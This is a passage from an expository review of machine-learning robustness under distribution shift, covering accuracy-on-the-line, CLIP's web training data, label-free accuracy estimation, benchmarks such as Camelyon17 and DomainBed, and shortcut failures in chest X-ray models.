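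The same equations suggest three cases in which the points should not all fall on a line. An opponent who knows the models can choose a Δ that hurts some of them far more than others. A model that has learned from additional data may already have information about Δ and end up above the line. Points can also scatter when the clouds change shape instead of just growing. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. Pictures vary much more in some directions than in others, so random noise of equal strength in every direction changes the shape of the data. R² was 0.44 with this noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

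### Models above the line

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy in the new condition minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score in the familiar one. If another model matched ResNet-152's 78.3% on the old ImageNet test but scored 72% on the new one, its effective robustness would be 5.3 points. The measure separates models that perform unusually well under a change from models that are more accurate in general.

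In the early 2020s, few models did much better on new pictures than their accuracy on the original test predicted. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) list several methods that sometimes produced such models, including removing many of a network's connections and training on pictures altered to resemble the new condition. They also looked for a measurable property that would explain which models exceed the prediction, such as how sharply a model's output changes when the picture changes slightly. None of the properties they tried explained this consistently well.

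The largest gains came from models trained on pictures from the web. The best known was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pictures and their captions, and it classifies a picture by finding the class description that fits it best. It did well on sketches, cartoons and paintings, where classifiers trained on ImageNet did badly. In 2022 Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness came from the make-up of its training data, and that the captions, the training method and the number of pictures mattered little. Their result left open whether varied photographs had taught CLIP to recognise objects in any style or it had seen many sketches and paintings during training.

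Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by controlling CLIP's training data. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and used about 200 million pictures after removing near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and cartoons) or unclear, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. By a strict count, at least 7.9% were renditions, or about 16 million pictures, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained new CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures each and tested them on cleaned-up collections.

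| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP models trained without renditions lost more than half of their accuracy on them. The original CLIP had been trained on sketches, which were new to models trained on ImageNet, so its high scores on sketches were weak evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar style. The models trained without renditions were small, but their loss was about as large with 57 million training pictures as with 4 million, which makes it less likely that size alone would remove it.

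An earlier study by some of the same researchers removed training pictures that were very similar to those in the test sets. CLIP still did well, which seemed to show that its success did not come from having similar pictures in its training data. But according to the later count, about 11 million renditions remained in the filtered training set. Removing close matches to the test pictures is therefore not enough to make a held-out condition, because pictures of other objects in the same style remain.

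Overlap of styles does not fully explain CLIP's effective robustness. On new collections of photographs, such as those showing objects from odd angles, the CLIP models trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as those trained on the random web sample. Web photographs may contain more odd angles than ImageNet does, so a finer kind of overlap might explain this result, but the experiment did not test that. Photographs also helped a little with renditions, because models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

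Web training also makes it harder to judge methods that learn from several conditions to handle a new one. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that these methods now usually start from a web-trained model. Their rising benchmark scores may therefore reflect better starting models instead of better ways of learning from varied conditions.

### When the line slopes downward

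Miller and colleagues found that for some changes in conditions, models' scores before and after the change did not follow a clear line. They found no change for which models that scored higher in the familiar condition consistently did worse in the new one. A later large study by Wenzel and colleagues also found no such trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues argued that such studies had missed trade-offs because of the models they compared.

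Most comparisons include many types of fully trained network. Different types often learn much the same features, so they cover only part of the possible behaviour. Teney and colleagues also scored models at every stage of training, and in one experiment on tissue slides they used a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. This revealed a downward slope. When they kept only conventionally trained models from the last stage and pooled all the starting points, the slope disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

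They found downward slopes of varying strength in four of five further collections. One contains bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut, like colour in the digit task. Researchers who use the score on familiar pictures to choose a model or decide when to stop training can reject the models that do best when the backgrounds no longer match.

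Wrong labels in the training data can also weaken or reverse the relationship between scores in familiar and new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. They selected the training images so that models could use the region of the world as a shortcut to the answer. With correct labels, models that scored higher in the familiar condition also scored higher in the new one. The researchers then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, an extreme amount, and trained models until they had memorised every wrong label. Among these models, higher familiar scores went with lower new ones. When training stopped before the models had memorised all the labels, the relationship remained positive but was weaker. The coloured digits showed the same reversal as the researchers raised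 the share of wrong labels.

A model can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to details of the picture that have nothing to do with its class. This may barely reduce accuracy in the familiar condition, but when those details change, they push the model towards wrong answers. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because at a given error rate a larger collection contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear models and noisy labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy in the familiar condition but lowered it in the new one.

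Both exceptions involve shortcuts, so the upward lines may partly reflect how researchers choose their test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets contain no harmful change in a shortcut, as Salaudeen and Koyejo suspected. Pooling pictures can also hide such changes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of pictures in which the usual pattern does not hold. An upward line in one test set is therefore poor evidence that the models' shortcuts will still work after the next change.

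### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled pictures from a new condition are often plentiful even when labels are scarce. Researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from its predictions on them, mainly in two ways.

One method uses agreement between models. In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that when models' accuracies on familiar and new data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. The method fails when models share a shortcut and agree on the same wrong answers.

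The other uses confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of familiar pictures. A method called average thresholded confidence sets a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 80% of those pictures. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 62% of the new pictures, the predicted accuracy is 62%. This works as long as the model's confidence drops when it starts making more mistakes.

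Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 collections, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked models by their true accuracy in the new condition, and counted a rank correlation above 0.7 as a success. Some of the results were:

| New condition | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Successful methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial noise, blur and similar changes | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
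| Objects in front of new backgrounds | 0.932 | 0.970 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| Later satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Blond men, after training mostly on blond women and dark-haired men | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |

Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial changes, where the methods do best. The new backgrounds were also a large change, but the methods may have worked because the backgrounds mostly changed the inputs and not the relation between inputs and answers. In the task with blond men, models tend to classify them as dark-haired with high confidence, because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. To check whether small subgroups were the problem, Yu and colleagues also scored the methods on single object classes without a strong shortcut, and the methods still worked. The estimates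 therefore seem to fail where a warning would matter most, when a shortcut stops working but the model remains confident.

Ranking models correctly doesn't establish how accurate each one will be. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, measured how far estimates of the error rate were from the truth, averaged over 18 test settings. Estimates from plain confidence were off by 12.3 points, those from an agreement method by 14.9 and those from thresholded confidence by about 8.5. Their own method, which combines the model's answers with CLIP's and uses the result in place of the missing labels, was off by 6.5 points. That error is more than half as large as the drop in ImageNet accuracy that Recht and colleagues found.

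No method was best everywhere. On handwritten digits, the new method was off by 12.4 points and plain confidence by only 2.0. Replacing CLIP's answers with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1 points, so CLIP's knowledge contributed less than one might expect. The authors expect the method to work less well where CLIP generalises poorly, but those cases are hard to identify in advance because it is uncertain which conditions are new to CLIP.

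Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank models without any pictures from the new condition. They show a model pairs of familiar pictures, some from the same class and some from different classes, and measure how much its output differs within each pair. The score is

1 − (average squared difference for same-class pairs) / (average squared difference for different-class pairs)

A high score means that the model's output depends mainly on the class rather than on other details of the picture. For 27 ImageNet models, the score had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with accuracy in each of five new conditions. Much of that correlation arises because models that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be more accurate in new conditions, but it was still at least 0.66 after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy.

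Because the score comes only from familiar pictures, it ranks the models in the same order whatever the new condition is. In Hanson and Jha's comparison of gut-camera pictures, the best model for Germany was not the best for Delhi, so choosing by score could not have given the best model for both.

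## Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

Some changes are much easier to test than others. A computer can add noise or fog to a photograph in a fraction of a second, but collecting and labelling pictures from another country can take months. If robustness were one general quality, developers could measure it with the easier changes and expect it to hold under the harder ones. Several large studies have checked this by testing the same models or training methods under many different shifts.

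### Artificial changes and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Developers had tried to make 86 of these models robust, for example by training them on altered pictures. The artificial changes included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. They also included adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm computes tiny pixel changes to make a given model fail. The natural changes used unaltered pictures, such as those in the rebuilt ImageNet test set, pictures of objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames.

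Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness instead of raw accuracy because better classifiers tend to score higher under every change. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Several models classified corrupted pictures very well but had little or no advantage on new photographs.

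Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped under several natural changes, and the gains were small and unreliable. One network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on the rebuilt test instead of the predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same images did no better than predicted.

Robustness carried over in a case where the two changes were similar. Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, as do a picture before and after an attack. On two video collections, the researchers scored each model on its worst frame in a short stretch. Models trained to withstand attacks scored 6.7 and 4.9 points higher on these frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But such training also lowers ordinary accuracy, and ResNet-50 networks trained this way still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on these frames than ResNet-50 networks trained without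 it.

Robustness to one artificial change does not even reliably carry over to another. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how similar the alterations used in training were to the corruptions used in testing, and found that models did better when the two were alike. When they tested on corruptions dissimilar to those in the standard benchmark, recent training methods lost much of their advantage.

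### Which scores predict success in a new condition

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for the best predictor over a much wider range of tasks. They took nine types of network already trained on ImageNet and retrained them for ten tasks, such as recognising animals in wildlife-camera pictures. They trained over 31,000 networks and formed 172 pairs of collections, each pairing a familiar collection with an unfamiliar one.

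The researchers ranked the networks in each pair by their error rate on the unfamiliar pictures and compared that ranking with several others. Error on ordinary familiar pictures had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with error on unfamiliar ones. Error on corrupted familiar pictures had a correlation of 0.44, but this fell to 0.01 after the researchers adjusted for ordinary error. The corruption test had mainly measured how good each network was at the task, which the ordinary test had already shown.

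Accuracy on other unfamiliar collections from the same task was the best predictor, and it remained informative after the adjustment. So for a network trained on photographs, accuracy on cartoons and paintings predicts accuracy on sketches better than accuracy on blurred photographs does. This is direct evidence for testing under varied conditions, but the researchers could check it in only six of the ten tasks because the other four had just one unfamiliar collection each.

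The averages hide large differences between tasks. For networks that handled office objects or drawings in several styles, higher scores under one condition mostly went with higher scores under another. Networks that checked which seats of a car were occupied often scored close to 100% in the car they had trained on but differed widely in other cars. For wildlife cameras in new places, the scores showed no clear pattern or stayed low.

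Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was an even less reliable predictor. Models that were better calibrated in the familiar condition tended to be more accurate on images from new wildlife cameras but less accurate on new satellite images. Calibration also carried over worse than any other property the researchers measured, so a model that is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident in one condition may be badly overconfident in another.

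### Twenty-six methods under single and combined shifts

Real-world shifts often occur together, as when a self-driving car encounters new weather and new driving habits in the same town. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, analyzed more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data from eight datasets.

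Five of the collections let the researchers control the shift. In one, the task is to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart while colour, background and size vary. The test set always contains every combination equally often, and the researchers create a shift by skewing the training set in one of three ways:

- a shortcut, where almost all squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, with 1% exceptions
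- scarcity, where red shapes are rare
- absence, where there are no blue shapes at all.

They also combined these shifts, for example by linking shape to colour while leaving out one background. Choosing different attributes for each shift gave 33 training sets per collection, or 165 pairs in total. The remaining three pairs came from wildlife cameras, satellite images and tissue slides, which contain natural mixtures of shifts.

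On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts grew, but the combined loss was not the sum of the separate losses. A shortcut alone lowered accuracy more than scarcity and absence together, and adding either of them to a shortcut made almost no further difference. One possible reason, suggested by the coloured shapes, is that a shortcut leaves little accuracy for a second shift to reduce. A model that relies entirely on colour gets a third of the balanced test pictures right, which is no better than guessing among three shapes. Jeon and colleagues based this comparison mainly on the coloured shapes and a collection of celebrity faces, because only with those could they keep the training sets about equal in size.

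They also found that a method that helped under one shift tended to help under the others, even if its inventors designed it for only one. The best methods overall were simple random alterations of the training images. The table shows how many points several methods gained or lost compared with ordinary training of the same network, ResNet-18. "Pre-trained" networks were first trained on ImageNet.

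| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pre-trained | Natural shifts, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alterations (RandAugment) | +9.0 | −2.0 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| Shortcut removal (PnD) | +5.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
| Training for the worst group (GroupDRO) | +0.8 | −5.7 | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | −2.6 | −14.4 | −1.3 | −3.7 |

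Gains on controlled shifts carried over to other controlled shifts better than to natural ones. For networks trained from scratch, the two methods with clear gains in the first column show none in the second, although each score on natural shifts is uncertain by about two points. Random alterations helped in both settings only when the network was pre-trained.

Random alterations also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so part of what carried over was probably better learning in general. The training sets were very small, with as few as 65 pictures for a shortcut in one collection, and a method that learns more from so few pictures should help in almost any setting.

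### Stronger versions of the same change

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, kept the kind of change fixed and varied its strength. They added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits and trained networks on clean digits and those with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 other methods. The small networks that did best at level 4 lost over 10 points on average at level 5. Under strong noise, they often did much worse than networks they had beaten at level 4.

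The next table gives the accuracy of each method's three best networks at level 4. Mixup trains on blended images, VREx is designed to equalise error across training conditions, and spectral decoupling discourages extreme outputs.

| Method | Small network, levels 4 / 5 / 6 | ResNet-50, levels 4 / 5 / 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78 / 48 / 27% | 97 / 84 / 55% |
| Mixup | 93 / 84 / 69% | 85 / 49 / 27% |
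| VREx | 90 / 74 / 53% | 65 / 32 / 17% |
| Spectral decoupling | 82 / 58 / 36% | 98 / 92 / 77% |

Accuracy fell sharply between levels 4 and 6, but the methods' ranking stayed largely the same. Across the nine methods for which Li and colleagues report these figures, the rank correlation between the two levels is 0.93 for the small network and about 0.8 for ResNet-50. The ranking changed far more between networks, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 between the small network and ResNet-50 at level 4. These correlations are rough, because there are only nine methods and trained copies of some of them differ widely. Still, Mixup scored 15 points higher than ordinary training in one network and 12 points lower in the other, so its benefit can't depend on the method alone.

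Heat maps of the digits suggest why accuracy under mild noise poorly predicts accuracy under strong noise. A network trained the ordinary way relied on small local details, while one trained with a method called CAD relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both were highly accurate on clean digits. The local details remain useful until the noise is strong enough to obscure them, and then the ordinary network's accuracy falls quickly.

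Training on the strongest version of a change does not always prepare a network for milder versions. Networks trained on heavy noise also handled milder noise, but training on steeply rotated digits did not carry over to slight rotations in the same way and could even reduce accuracy on them. Adding the darkest simulated low-light pictures to the training set also reduced accuracy on normal pictures.

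CLIP, the model that learned from web pictures and captions, was also fragile under noise. Li and colleagues retrained only its last layer on clean digits and compared it with networks trained from scratch. The two were about equally accurate on clean digits, but at the mildest noise level one version of CLIP lost over 40 points more accuracy than the networks trained from scratch. Under rotation, CLIP was slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that web pictures contain many tilted objects but very little noise of this kind.

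### Shortcut tests that disagree

Robustness to shortcuts may not be a single skill, because different tests of it can favour different methods. These tests usually divide their pictures into groups, such as landbirds in front of water, and score each method by its accuracy in the group where it does worst. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores on several of these tests. Scores on Waterbirds, which has misleading backgrounds, were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which shows objects and animals in different surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores had a standard deviation of about six points on each test, so the methods were not simply tied.

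Bell and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging whether a test is valid. A model trained in the ordinary way must do clearly worse on some groups than on others (ERM failure). The test must give different methods different scores (discriminative power). Its results must also agree more with those of similar tests than with those of dissimilar ones (convergent validity).

For the last criterion, they needed a measure of similarity. They trained two versions of a network on each test's data, one in the ordinary way and one that gives more weight to examples from small groups, which discourages shortcuts. They then calculated

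K = log (P_reweighted / P_ordinary)

where each P is the probability that the version assigns to the correct answers in the worst group. K is high when the shortcut is what makes the task hard. It was 2.39 for a test with celebrity faces, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made matters worse. The clash between Waterbirds and NICO++ is therefore weak evidence that resistance to shortcuts fails to carry over, because NICO++ hardly measures it.

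Some popular tests did not meet the criteria. In ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, accuracy after ordinary training had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a language test, met the first two criteria, but its agreement with other tests did not depend on how similar those tests were to it.

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers with a new problem find the test with the closest K and use the method that did best on it. In trials on eight datasets, this strategy was the best, or tied for best, of the three tested on five. But it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of only about a third of a point over using the method with the best average across all tests, with results ranging from 3.6 points worse to 2.2 points better. One success was also easy, because the nearest match for Waterbirds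 was a copy of it with city and countryside backgrounds.

### How far the results conflict

Jeon and colleagues found that accuracy gains carried over from one change to another, while Taori and colleagues mostly did not. Jeon and colleagues counted all of a method's extra accuracy, including what it would have gained without any shift, whereas Taori and colleagues subtracted the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. Both results can hold if most of what carries over is general ability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models, in which task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how consistent their answers were across set-ups.

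The studies also differ in whether they followed a training method or a finished model from one shift to the next. Jeon and colleagues retrained every method for each skewed training set, so their result helps someone choose a training method but does not establish that one finished model will stay accurate under several changes. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and, during training, repeatedly scored them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. After they removed the effect of accuracy on the familiar collection, higher accuracy on one new collection went with higher accuracy on another for some models and lower accuracy for others. Larger models showed no clearer pattern. One model scored 86% on one new collection and 50%, the level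 of guessing, on another.

This distinction does not explain why Bell and colleagues are less optimistic than Jeon and colleagues, because both compared methods. The choice between average and worst-group accuracy probably matters. GroupDRO barely differed from ordinary training in Jeon and colleagues' controlled tests, which averaged over all combinations of attributes, but it had the best average score of all the methods in Bell and colleagues' comparison, which counted only the worst group. A method that improves accuracy on a small group while lowering it on others can do very well on worst-group accuracy without raising average accuracy.

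Even when the ranking of models stays the same from one change to another, the size of the loss may differ. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict where road users will be a few seconds later. They held back three kinds of traffic scene in turn: scenes with many irrelevant road users deleted, scenes with more potential for accidents, and scenes with unusual road layouts. The table shows the error in metres at the end of the best of six predicted paths, with the increase over familiar scenes in brackets.

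| Model | No shift | Road users deleted | More dangerous scenes | Unusual road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 | 2.94 (+21%) | 2.36 (+11%) | 2.93 (+8%) |
| AutoBot | 2.50 | 3.34 (+27%) | 3.35 (+21%) | 3.46 (+37%) |
| MTR | 3.32 | 3.93 (+21%) | 3.52 (+11%) | 3.49 (+8%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 | 5.45 (+23%) | 4.14 (+8%) | 4.56 (+17%) |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, so a test without any shift would have identified the most accurate one for all three. It would not have shown that AutoBot's error would rise by more than a third on unusual roads while Wayformer's rose by 8%. The best model also depends on the measure. AutoBot's predicted paths came too close to other road users least often in all three kinds of scene, and Wayformer's did so more than twice as often in the dangerous ones.

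How similar the changes are explains much of the remaining disagreement. Robustness to attacks carried over to neighbouring video frames, and robustness to some drawing styles carried over to others, but robustness to artificial noise hardly carried over to new photographs. Yet accuracy collapsed between level 4 and level 5 noise, which look very much alike. People also need to judge similarity before they have results from the new condition, and they can't use K for this because calculating it requires labelled examples from the new problem.

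## Tissue slides and chest X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals

Doctors at different hospitals can look for the same diseases with similar equipment, so one might expect a program that reads images well at three hospitals to do so at a fourth. Researchers often use Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, to test that expectation.

The images come from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the areas to which breast cancer had spread. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of ten benchmarks for distribution shift, divides the slides into about 450,000 small patches. The task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Developers train on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, use 34,904 from a fourth to choose settings, and test on 85,054 from a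 fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked least like those from the other hospitals. The five hospitals are therefore not exchangeable, and one chosen at random would probably have been an easier test.

They trained the same network ten times and changed only the random seed, which fixes the starting point and other chance elements of training.

| Source of the patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten copies |
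|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, patches held back | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a new copy of this network, which scored 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from unfamiliarity. These drops are probably larger than usual, though, because Koh and colleagues chose their ten tasks for their large drops in accuracy and left out other real shifts under which it hardly fell.

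"Accuracy on the Line" found that accuracy on familiar data closely tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data for many other shifts, but not for Camelyon17. Networks that scored about 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to about 95% at the fifth hospital. Averaging ten training runs for each type of network did not remove the spread.

### Stains, seeds and slides

Pathologists dye tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. According to Koh and colleagues, earlier work found that staining accounts for most of the difference between these hospitals' slides. A network can learn rules that depend on the shades it has seen, and three hospitals supply only a few. If several rules work equally well on those shades, the random seed may determine which one the network learns.

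*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) supports this explanation. The researchers kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its last step, which turns the network's features into an answer, while searching for solutions that differed from each other. Accuracy at the new hospitals varied even more among these solutions than among whole networks trained from different seeds. The network often already had the features needed for a good answer, but the training patches didn't favor the solutions that would also work at new hospitals.

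Developers who know that colour is the problem can randomly alter the colours of the training images or convert all images to a standard colouring. Koh and colleagues report that such colour alterations closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals in an earlier study of the same slides. In "Accuracy on the Line", strong general-purpose alterations greatly reduced the spread in scores at the fifth hospital without removing it. Training on ImageNet first did not make the training-hospital scores any more informative.

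Some of the spread may come from the test set. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so a network that misjudges the colour of one slide can make thousands of related mistakes. The same researchers imitated this by building a test set from altered copies of a few images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Scores on that test set varied much more from model to model. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

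Results at the fourth hospital were a poor guide to results at the fifth. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) gives results for six training methods at both. The methods include CORAL, which makes the average and spread of a network's features match across the training hospitals, and IB-IRM, a variant of invariant risk minimization.

| Method | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
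|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| GroupDRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| VREx | 82.3% | 71.5% |
| IB-IRM | 80.5% | 68.9% |

The two best methods at the fourth hospital were the two worst at the fifth, and the rank correlation between the columns is about −0.8. Most of this order could be chance, because there are only six methods and copies of the same method differ by 6 to 8 points at the fifth hospital. CORAL's 11-point deficit against ordinary training is harder to attribute to chance.

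Test records look more useful when the networks differ more in quality. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 networks of many types and compared their accuracy at the training hospitals with their accuracy elsewhere. The correlation was 0.99 for the fourth hospital and 0.80 for the fifth, but the rank correlations were only 0.81 and 0.48. The ordinary correlations are probably higher because some very weak networks did badly everywhere. A buyer could use the training-hospital scores to rule out those networks, but would find it much harder to pick the best of the others.

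### Choosing a model for a condition nobody has seen

Some networks did well at all five hospitals, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to pick them out using only the first four. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, treat this choice as a learning problem in its own right, because it depends on an assumption about how the new condition relates to the old ones. They compare three rules:

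- Hold back some examples from every training condition, pool them, and take the model that does best on the pool. This assumes that the new condition resembles the training conditions.
- For each candidate setting, run a leave-one-condition-out test within the training conditions. Take the setting with the best average, then retrain on all of them. This assumes that old and new conditions come from one population.
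- Take the model that does best on labelled examples from the new condition itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't accept it as a fair way to compare methods, since developers are supposed to have no such examples.

Setting aside a fourth hospital resembles the second rule, but the same hospital is left out every time. On Camelyon17, choosing networks this way gave better results than choosing them on held-back patches from the training hospitals, but it was still not enough to identify the networks that would do well at the fifth hospital.

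A small amount of labelled data from the new hospital makes it much easier to choose a model. *Predicting is not Understanding* set aside 1% of the fifth hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000. Models' accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy at that hospital. Patches from a single slide would probably be less informative.

How researchers choose models also affects which training methods look good. Someone who tunes a new method more carefully than its rivals can report progress where there is none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, and tested nine methods on it with the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, when carefully run, matched the specialised methods.

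It also beat the best published averages on several collections, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on the four styles of picture and 67.5% against 65.5% on office and household objects. These comparisons are less fair because most earlier researchers had used smaller networks. They still suggest that a larger network and simple image alterations helped at least as much as years of work on specialised methods.

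Koh and colleagues found much the same outside ordinary photographs. They compared ordinary training with CORAL, invariant risk minimization and GroupDRO, and ordinary training scored best on eight of ten tasks. CORAL beat it by 1.8 points on wildlife camera images. The large exception was detecting toxic comments, where GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%. That group was a minority already present in the training data, so GroupDRO could give it more weight. It cannot do this for a hospital that is missing from the data.

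In 2026 the advantage of specialised methods was still small on many tasks. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They chose models using the first of the three rules. The last column shows the performance of networks trained on the new condition itself.

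| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative opinion in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Faults in motors under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |

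Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the first two rows better than the last two. MOOSA, which adds side tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, beat ordinary training in all four rows. MBCD did best in the kitchens but fell below ordinary training on opinions and motors, so its success on one task was weak evidence that it would succeed on another. Some bad failures are also not visible in the averages. For example, ordinary training scored between 76% and 84% on three of the motor's operating conditions but 42% on the fourth.

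*Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary training is hard to beat mainly because most benchmarks are vision tasks in which one classifier can do well in every condition (λ is small in Ben-David and colleagues' bound). Chest X-rays give a reason to doubt a more hopeful explanation, that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice.

### X-rays on which better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts hidden inside good average results. Their method, OODSelect, searches a new condition for a set of images on which models that do better in the familiar conditions do worse. The main example uses chest X-rays from five hospital systems, and the task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. The method has three steps:

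1. Train many models on the familiar conditions, here 1,800 models on X-rays from four of the systems, and measure their accuracy on held-back images from the same four.
2. Record which models classify each image from the fifth system correctly. This gives a large table of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each of the 71,433 images.
3. Choose a number of images, S, and search for a set of about that size on which new accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with familiar accuracy.

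Trying every possible set would take far too long. The researchers instead give each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually to make this quantity as small as possible:

correlation + penalty × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and most weights end up near 0 or 1.

Across all the new X-rays, the correlation between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a selected set of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose network A scores 80% in the familiar conditions and network B scores 90%. Of 1,000 new images, 770 belong to the selected set, and A gets 616 of these right while B gets 585. On the other 230, A gets 115 right and B gets 207. B gets more right overall, 792 to 731, even though A is more accurate on the selected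 set.

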